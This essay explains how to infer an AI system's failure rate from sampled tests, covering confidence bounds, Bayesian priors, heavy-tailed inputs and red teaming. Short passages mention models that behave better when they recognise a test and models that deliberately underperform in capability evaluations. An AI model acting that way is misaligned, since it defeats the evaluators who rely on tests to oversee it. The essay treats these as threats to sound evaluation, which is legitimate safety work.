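# Inferring the Safety of AI Systems from Sampled Inputs

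## Input distributions, failure rates and safety claims

Before releasing an AI system, its developer tests it on a sample of inputs. A chat assistant, a diagnostic program or a self-driving car will meet far more situations than anyone could test, so the people who decide on its release have to infer from the sample how it will behave in the rest. Engineers have made such inferences about ordinary software and safety equipment for decades. They are harder to make about large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because users can type anything, the same request can produce different answers, and people often disagree about whether an answer was bad.

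Suppose a chat assistant handles a billion requests a day and its developer has tested it on 10,000. This gap is realistic. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries.

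Testing a small fraction of inputs can be informative, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. This is why pollsters can learn about a country of many millions by questioning a thousand people. But the assistant's developer wants to detect a much smaller difference than a pollster who wants to tell 48% from 52%. The developer wants to tell a failure rate of zero from a failure rate of one in 100,000, and 10,000 tests are too few for that.

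### What a failure rate measures

An input distribution gives the probability of each input a system might receive. Software engineers call it an operational profile. An input means everything the system works from, including the earlier turns of a conversation. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. The distribution matters because reliability depends on how a program is used as well as on the program itself. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that one of two people running the same software can keep hitting a fault that the other almost never meets.

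A failure is an unsafe behaviour that the testers have defined, ideally before they start. The grader is the person or tool that decides whether an output is a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the grader to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

Chance enters twice: in which input arrives, and in what the model does with it, since a language model picks each next word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) at random from a distribution that it computes. Jones and colleagues call the probability that one fixed input produces the unsafe behaviour its elicitation probability. The failure rate is then the average elicitation probability over the input distribution:

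$$p = \sum_x D(x)\, e(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ arrives and $e(x)$ is its elicitation probability. Suppose that one request in a thousand asks about mixing household chemicals, that the assistant answers 1% of those dangerously, and that it never fails on anything else. Its failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. That comes to 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The developer's 10,000 tests would contain about ten of the chemical requests, and most likely all ten answers would be fine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the chance of seeing no failure at this rate and sample size as 90.5%.

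Testers often ignore the second source of chance. *Jailbreaking* means wording a request to get around a model's safety training, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that tests of it often draw a single output per input, as if an input either always worked or never did. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) instead ran the same prompts many times on a small Google model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it. The failure rate was about 5.4% at the least random setting and 7.6% at a more random one. Estimates from only a few samples per prompt started near zero and rose as samples were added. The paper concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk, but that is too strong as a general rule, because one output from each of many freshly drawn prompts still gives the right failure rate on average. One output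 can't, however, show that an individual prompt is safe. If the elicitation probability is 1%, a single try will probably look safe, but someone who sends the same request a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting the bad answer at least once.

The number of failures in a test depends partly on luck. An upper confidence bound allows for this by using a method that gives a limit below the true failure rate no more than a stated percentage of the time. A clean run of 10,000 requests, meaning one with no observed failures, gives the assistant a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000. The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own 10,000 requests and used this method, at most one team in twenty would get a bound below the true rate. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate at this bound would mean about 300,000 failures daily.

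### Four claims that people run together

After a clean run, the developer might say any of the following.

| Claim about the assistant | What it requires beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|
| No failure occurred in the 10,000 tests. | An accurate record of the tests |
| On requests like those in the tests, it fails less than 3 times in 10,000 (95% confidence). | Random, independent draws from a stated distribution, and a reliable grader |
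| In deployment, it fails less than 3 times in 10,000. | A reason to think that deployment resembles the tests |
| It cannot fail. | A proof that covers every input and every possible output |

A clean record on 10,000 requests is evidence about other requests only if the tester drew those 10,000 at random from a larger population. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has larger margins of error because they also account for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set without differing detectably on the wider population.

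Most of the trouble lies in the step from tests to deployment. Kaur points out that a clean run places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless we assume some link between the two distributions. All the failures could be on inputs that almost never appear in the tests but that users send constantly. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. Suppose the assistant fails on every request in some dialect, and that these requests make up one in 100,000 of the test distribution and one in 100 of real traffic. The chance of a clean run is still about 90%. The bound of 3 in 10,000 is correct for the test distribution, but in deployment the assistant fails ten million times a day.

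A weaker assumption than identical distributions can also link the tests to deployment. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate on the test distribution, and the bound becomes 3 in 1,000. The test results can't justify the factor of ten, so it needs a separate argument, which people often leave out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing the structured arguments that developers use to justify a release, gives a typical example of inductive reasoning in which someone infers that a new model is safe because it matches the benchmark scores of predecessors that have been used safely for a year. That year of use is evidence about how the predecessors behave in deployment, and the new model has only its benchmark scores.

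No number of clean tests can prove that a system cannot fail. One reproduced failure refutes that claim, but a clean run is nearly as likely for a system that fails very rarely as for one that never does. Proof requires formal verification, which shows mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated domain. Researchers have verified small networks this way, including one for aircraft collision avoidance. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, regard the method as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and Nazeri and colleagues judge that existing techniques do not readily carry over to language models. The claim that a system cannot fail is usually false for language models anyway, because they choose words at random and, as Nazeri and colleagues observe, the probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero.

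### When the inference is sound

A bound on the failure rate in deployment depends on five conditions: the test inputs come from the deployment distribution, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the grader is reliable, and testing does not alter the system's behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail without the results looking odd.

To match the deployment distribution, a test must reproduce the circumstances of use as well as the words. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversation openings through an unreleased model to forecast how often it would misbehave. For one behaviour, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 but observed 35.2 after release. They trace most of that error to differences between the simulated and live environments, and a smaller part to a change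 in what users were asking.

Trials are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Test writers commonly break this condition by producing many prompts from a few templates. If the assistant refuses one of 25 versions of a request, it will probably refuse the other 24, so the 25 tests provide much less information than 25 independent tests would. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would provide as much information as the correlated tests. By Kaur's formula, if prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 2,900. Counting five sampled answers to the same prompt as five independent trials is the same mistake.

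Developers also keep changing their systems. They adjust the model's standing instructions, connect new tools, and swap in new versions, and each change makes earlier test results a weaker guide to the system in use. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

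When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can raise more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The 10,000 tests will then yield about ten false alarms and most likely no real failures. Missed failures are more dangerous. If the grader misses half of all failures, the true failure rate could be twice the bound. The grading rule also determines what counts as a failure. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, one that flags borderline answers, produces a higher failure rate from the same model.

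The last condition has no counterpart in the testing of valves or circuit breakers. Some models show evaluation awareness, an ability or tendency to recognise tests, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will pass any number of them without a failure.

### Average case and worst case

How often a system fails is a separate question from whether any input makes it fail, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. So a program can fail on many inputs and still be very reliable for any one user.

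A low failure rate is less reassuring when a system has many users. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. If each of a billion people encountered a fault once in 5,000 years, together they would encounter it about 550 times a day. For the gravest harms, the average failure rate may not be what matters. Jones and colleagues work with the probability of at least one failure across all the requests in a deployment, because a single failure can be catastrophic. If the assistant handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

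Averages can also hide failures that are systematic and concentrated. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of medical questions. All 34 got the worst-answered question wrong, and 33 of them made an error that the study classed as high-risk. One question accounts for only half a percentage point of an average over 200 questions. A doctor who asked that question and checked the answer against a second model would probably have found that the two agreed.

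Rare inputs matter because of two threats, which *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda, already treated as separate problems. One is the heavy tail, a distribution in which rare or extreme cases together hold a large share of the probability or of the harm. A kind of request that makes up one in a million of the assistant's traffic arrives a thousand times a day and has a 1% chance of appearing anywhere in the tests. A hundred thousand such kinds would make up a tenth of all traffic, and the tests would include about one in a hundred of them. The bound on the overall failure rate still holds, because a random sample represents the rare kinds as a group, but the tester knows nothing about most of them individually. If one of those kinds leads to deaths and the others lead to rude replies, a rate that counts every failure equally is the wrong measure.

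An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make the system fail, often after studying its responses, unlike the rare cases in a heavy tail, which nobody intends. Consider two assistants that both fail once in 100,000 requests. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any request, while the second always fails on one request in 100,000 and never on the rest. Random testing with one answer per request cannot tell them apart, and they are equally safe for ordinary users. An attacker gets almost nothing from the first, but with the second needs to find only one bad request, and can then send it repeatedly and post it for others to use. Attackers deliberately shift the input distribution towards the system's weak points, so no sample of past traffic represents it. Levy and Perl therefore limit their proposed statistical certificates to failures that arise by chance and exclude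 attacks.

Testers look for such inputs by red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that cause unsafe behaviour. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader scored as having caused it. This is not a failure rate, because testers, not users, choose the attempts. Zhao compares red teaming to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and measuring a failure rate to the driving examination. Testers can get a failure rate from deliberately hard tests only if they know how much more common each hard case is in the tests than in real use and weight the results to match, a technique called importance sampling.

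## What a test run with no failures proves

The bound of 3 in 10,000 comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

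The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is almost exactly $-p$. For 10,000 trials, the approximation gives 3 in 10,000, and the exact bound is 2.995 in 10,000. The approximation is less accurate for ten trials, where it gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 patients. Drug regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the resulting figure can be well above the true frequency. A higher confidence level changes only the numerator, which rises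 from 3 to 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. If the chat assistant had failed once in its 10,000 tests, its 95% bound would have been 4.7 in 10,000 instead of 3.

The assistant's developer would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound from 3 in 10,000 to one in a billion, or about one failure a day. That is three days of the assistant's traffic, and someone or something would have to grade every answer.

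To say how probable a failure rate is after the tests, we need to know how probable it was before them. The bound is calculated without that information, so it doesn't give a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it, though people often read it that way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor who expected the new one to be similar would have thought a rate of 1.8% very unlikely before seeing any data.

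### How far a clean run should change a belief

One way to separate the evidence from the prior belief is to ask how much more likely a clean run is under one failure rate than under another. Kaur compares a higher rate $p_u$ with a lower one $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

and multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means that the test taught us nothing. Kaur usually sets the lower rate at half the higher one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who gave the two rates equal odds would then put the higher one at 43%. The chat assistant's 10,000 clean tests do even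 less to separate one in 100,000 from one in 200,000: the ratio is 0.95, which moves a 50% belief to 49%.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean tests that would multiply the odds by a chosen factor $\tau$:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}, \qquad r = \frac{p_s}{p_u}$$

Kaur derives $\tau$ from the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, they should want those odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, about 9,200 if it is one in 1,000, and about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

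Any limit on the number of tests therefore sets a failure rate below which a developer learns little from a clean run. Kaur puts this boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000, assuming at most 100,000 independent tests and requiring only that a clean run halve the odds of the suspected rate against a rate half as high. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The boundary would be ten times lower with a million tests, and it would be halved if the suspected rate were compared with zero instead.

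We can see the same limits more directly by calculating the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes a test run with no failures. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
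| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A few hundred prompts are usually enough to catch a system that fails once in 100 requests, but they rarely catch one that fails once in 10,000. Because such tests can detect frequent failures, Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless.

The paper also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, because seeing no failures is surprising when failures are common. With 520 prompts, this happens when the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. At 1%, a clean run carries 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure carries 2.8, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

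The result is less striking than it sounds. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times, so a run with only one failure is also evidence for the lower rate. By Kaur's formula, this is true whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%. A clean run outweighs a single failure that favors the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer harms, the single failure is stronger evidence, about 266 times as strong as the clean run when the higher rate is one in 100,000.

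Comparing two models takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight published test suites, meaning their chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another. If the worse model fails on 1% of prompts, the power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100 questions. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, reaches 18.7%, and AdvBench reaches 22.6%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If the worse model fails on 8% of prompts, half of the suites have enough prompts for 80% power.

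These figures don't measure the quality of the suites, since the calculation distinguishes them only by their number of prompts. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, taking them from published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, which makes any suite with many prompts built from a few templates look more informative than it is. Showing that one model fails less than 1% of the time is easier. It takes 299 prompts with no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts.

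### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers also use clean runs to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack on its own. In each trial, the evaluator tries to get the model to perform the task and hopes that it fails. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, assumes that the model's rate is at least that high, and rejects the assumption only if it would make the observed results very improbable. If the model never succeeds, the test reduces to the rule of three, so rejecting a threshold of 1% requires about 300 independent trials.

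Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that such a procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing for many capabilities requires more trials for each. Suppose that a model has twenty dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and that the evaluator tests each one separately at the 5% standard. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by twenty, which roughly doubles the number of clean trials needed for each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited findings of "no capability" rested on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

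More trials don't help if the tests fail to draw out what the model can do. A model may fail because the evaluator prompted it badly, or because it was deliberately underperforming. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, expects anyone who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability to explain why the tests were good enough to rule out both. It also says that confidence in such an argument should fall as the model's results approach the danger threshold.

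A conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate. Anthropic argued that its models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The evaluation nonprofit METR agreed that the risk was very low, but in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on information that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

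### Failure rates of one in a billion

Aviation rules commonly require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it looks, because a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

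They asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude when a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate $\lambda$, and represented ignorance by treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. After the clean period, the probability density of $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that density:

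$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing, so one would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to get even odds of another billion. For the chat assistant, 10,000 clean tests give an even chance of another 10,000 clean answers. The chance of getting through a day of a billion requests without a failure is about one in 100,000.

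The exact figure of one half depends on the prior used to represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini call their flat prior "rather unrealistic", and another standard prior gives 71%. This difference is small compared with the gap of several orders of magnitude between what the aircraft rules require and what a test can show.

They also tried a prior that favours the program. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the engineer has to start out believing that the chance is 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

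In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli then looked at ways to speed up testing. A system is much easier to assess if it receives few inputs in use and testers can run it quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they don't benefit. Chat assistants are easier to test because the requirement applies to requests and a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. But Butler and Finelli warn that deciding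 whether an output is correct often takes far longer than producing it, and this is a bigger problem for a paragraph of medical advice than for the angle of a wing flap.

Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. They thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method of judging outputs were trustworthy. They also objected to readers who attributed to them the view that nobody could validate software beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its assessors can collect.

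Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. In failure data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 repairs, and 70 times after 130 repairs. Frequent faults show up early, and those that remain take longer to find and matter less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free testing before the repair is only partial evidence about the repaired system. The same caution applies to a chat assistant that passes 10,000 tests only after its developer has corrected the failures from an earlier run on the same tests.

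Another possible way around the problem is to combine several imperfect systems. If three separately written programs decide by majority, and each fails independently once in a million runs, the combined system fails about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish this independence by testing. They imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

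According to Littlewood and Strigini, part of the explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Developers of chat assistants face the same question when they add a filter to catch the model's bad answers. If the model fails on one request in 1,000 and the filter misses one bad answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the requests the model fails on are no harder than usual for the filter.

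### Adding a prior belief to the tests

Developers and regulators usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its makers built it, how similar systems have behaved and what other checks it has passed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can honestly supply one, so they make up parts of it, and after a run with no failures those parts can determine the result. For the 167 patients who received the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues tried various priors that all supposedly express ignorance, and the resulting 95% limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

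Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many distributions fit that statement. The method picks the one that gives the least support to the claim under assessment, namely that the failure rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is a looser limit than the goal. For a clean run, the worst case places the whole of $\theta$ exactly at the goal and all remaining probability just above $p$, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the claim of at least

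$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant aimed for a failure rate of one in a million and now wants to claim that the rate is at most one in 100,000. The formula gives these results for three assessors who differ only in how confident they were that the developer had met that goal.

| Confidence before testing that the goal was met | Confidence in the claim after 10,000 clean tests | After 100,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
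|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 21.5% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 52.2% | 71.1% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 95.7% | 83,000 |

The rule of three would require 300,000 clean tests for the same claim, although its 95% means something different, as the contrast agent example showed. The optimistic assessor needs little more than a quarter of that number, and the sceptic needs nearly twice that number. Zhao and colleagues find a similar spread in the mileage that a self-driving car would need. The 10,000 tests that the developer ran change each assessor's probability for the claim by no more than about two percentage points. A million clean tests would raise all three probabilities above 99.8%. The prior therefore matters most when there are few tests compared with the number in which one failure would be expected at the rate in question.

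The assessor cannot become confident that the failure rate is below the goal, however many tests the system completes without a failure. The assessor never said how probable lower rates were, so the method assumes that a system that meets its goal only just meets it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate.

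Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also use the method to derive the lowest probability, given a partial prior, that a system will handle its next $m$ demands without failing. For the assessor who was 90% confident in the assistant, 10,000 clean tests give at least a 96% chance that the next 10,000 will be clean too. For the one who was 10% confident, the lower bound is only 48%, close to the one half that Littlewood and Strigini found for someone with no opinion. The worst-case distribution here differs from the one behind the table. It places the first assessor's remaining 10% of probability at a failure rate of about 7 in 100,000, which is low enough for the system to have passed the tests but high enough that it could well fail in the next 10,000 demands. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's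 conservatism as "relative, not absolute" because an assumption that is cautious for one question may be too optimistic for another.

Winkler and colleagues go further and argue that analysts facing this problem shouldn't try to be conservative at all. Their example is the newborn daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Using that limit as the rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while a prior that drew on expert advice gives 5.3%. Being cautious about the test therefore made the illness look less likely. Similarly, someone who assumed a high false-alarm rate for a safety monitor on an AI system would dismiss its first alarm.

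They recommend stating everything one believes as a full distribution and using all of it. This is good advice for an analyst who only wants the right answer, but a developer seeking permission to release a product has a reason to choose a favourable distribution. A method that requires one number and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else leaves less room for this, although the developer can still exaggerate that number.

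After an update, the value of the old version's test record depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to cases where the assessor believes this but isn't certain. Suppose the old assistant has passed the 83,000 clean tests that the optimistic assessor requires. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no tests of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the formula requires about 24,000 more clean tests. At 80%, it requires about 219,000, far more than the old version needed from scratch. The requirement can be larger for the new version because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version had met the goal, but has only the comparison with the old version as a reason to trust the new one.

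The argument then depends on what justifies $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and on simple safety devices that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops a car. A chat assistant has few parts of that kind, so its developer would have to rely more on the record of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and one starts with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Five earlier models that all met the goal of one failure in a million would justify 86% confidence in the sixth, provided that it is the same kind of product, and about 128,000 clean tests would then be enough for the claim of one in 100,000. If one of the five had missed the goal, the same reasoning would give 71%, and the number of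 tests would rise to about 225,000.

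## Heavy-tailed inputs and heavy-tailed harms

These calculations treat all failures as interchangeable. Repairing the faults also requires knowing which inputs cause failures, and insuring against failures requires knowing how much each one costs. Three heavy tails can make both hard to learn from a sample.

| Tail | Example for the chat assistant | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Input tail: many kinds of input, each of them rare | Thousands of odd medical questions, each asked a few times a day | Finding and fixing every fault |
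| Elicitation tail: a few inputs with unusually high elicitation probabilities | One wording that gets a dangerous answer half the time, when most wordings get it once in a million tries | Judging the worst inputs from typical ones |
| Harm tail: a few failures with very large harm | One answer that leads to many deaths, among thousands of rude replies | Estimating expected harm |

None of the three affects the upper confidence bound on the failure rate if the tests are independent random draws from the deployment distribution. The bound does not depend on how many kinds of fault the assistant has.

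The elicitation tail causes problems when testers reuse prompts. Suppose the developer again tests the two assistants that both fail once in 100,000 requests, this time sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The assistant that is equally likely to fail on any request will produce about ten failures in the million answers, and its chance of producing none is one in 22,000. The assistant that always fails on a few requests and never on the rest still has a 90% chance of producing none, because extra answers to the same prompt only repeat the first result.

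Safety training could well leave failures concentrated in this way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that safety training can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it, and it may work better on requests developers thought of than on strange ones. If so, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 prompts is a poor guide to the highest among a billion, and forecasts for large deployments have to model this tail.

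### A billion miles with little improvement

A heavy tail of inputs is a problem when developers try to make a system safe by testing it and repairing whatever goes wrong. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) imagined two fleets of self-driving cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One fleet faces 100 hazards and the other 100,000. Both drive a billion test miles, and their engineers repair every fault they find.

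| | 100 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per meeting with any one hazard | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different hazards met | Almost certainly all 100, about ten times each | About 995, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise after the repairs | Most likely no hazards left | 1.01 million |

The two tests measure the failure rate equally well, since each produces about 1,000 surprises. But the second fleet's engineers have removed only 1% of its hazards. They would need about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls this approach "drive/fail/fix" and warns that a heavy tail of surprises could keep it from ever reaching acceptable safety.

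The example optimistically assumes that every repair works. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. The essay also explains that there are so many hazards because many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car at a stop sign should stop and then drive on if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, but stay stopped if a construction worker is holding the sign up. Koopman doubts that anyone will solve this training problem in the foreseeable future. Robotaxi companies already use remote human assistants as a fallback, but this helps only if the car detects that it needs help.

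In another respect, the example is too pessimistic, because one repair can remove many related hazards. *Efficient Scaling via Automatic Scenario Discovery*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, describes a tool at the driving-technology company Mobileye that identifies the type of situation that caused a failure, then finds or generates many variants of it. If each repair in Koopman's second fleet removed 100 related hazards, the fleet would face 1,000 classes of hazard, each about once in a billion miles. The test would reveal about 63% of these classes, and repairing them would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. That improvement is still far short of what the first fleet achieves.

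Koopman chose these numbers for illustration, and he put a question mark in the title of the slide where he calls the real world heavy-tailed. Developers need a way to tell which of these fleets their own resembles.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

They can do this by counting the kinds of case that they have met exactly once. Suppose that the chat assistant's developer sorts the 10,000 test requests into kinds and gets these counts:

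| Times a kind appeared | Number of kinds | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 600 | 600 |
| Twice | 200 | 400 |
| 3 to 10 times | 300 | 1,500 |
| More than 10 times | 150 | 7,500 |
| Total | 1,250 | 10,000 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next request is of a kind never seen is the number of kinds seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of requests:

$$\hat{P}(\text{new kind}) = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{600}{10{,}000} = 6\%$$

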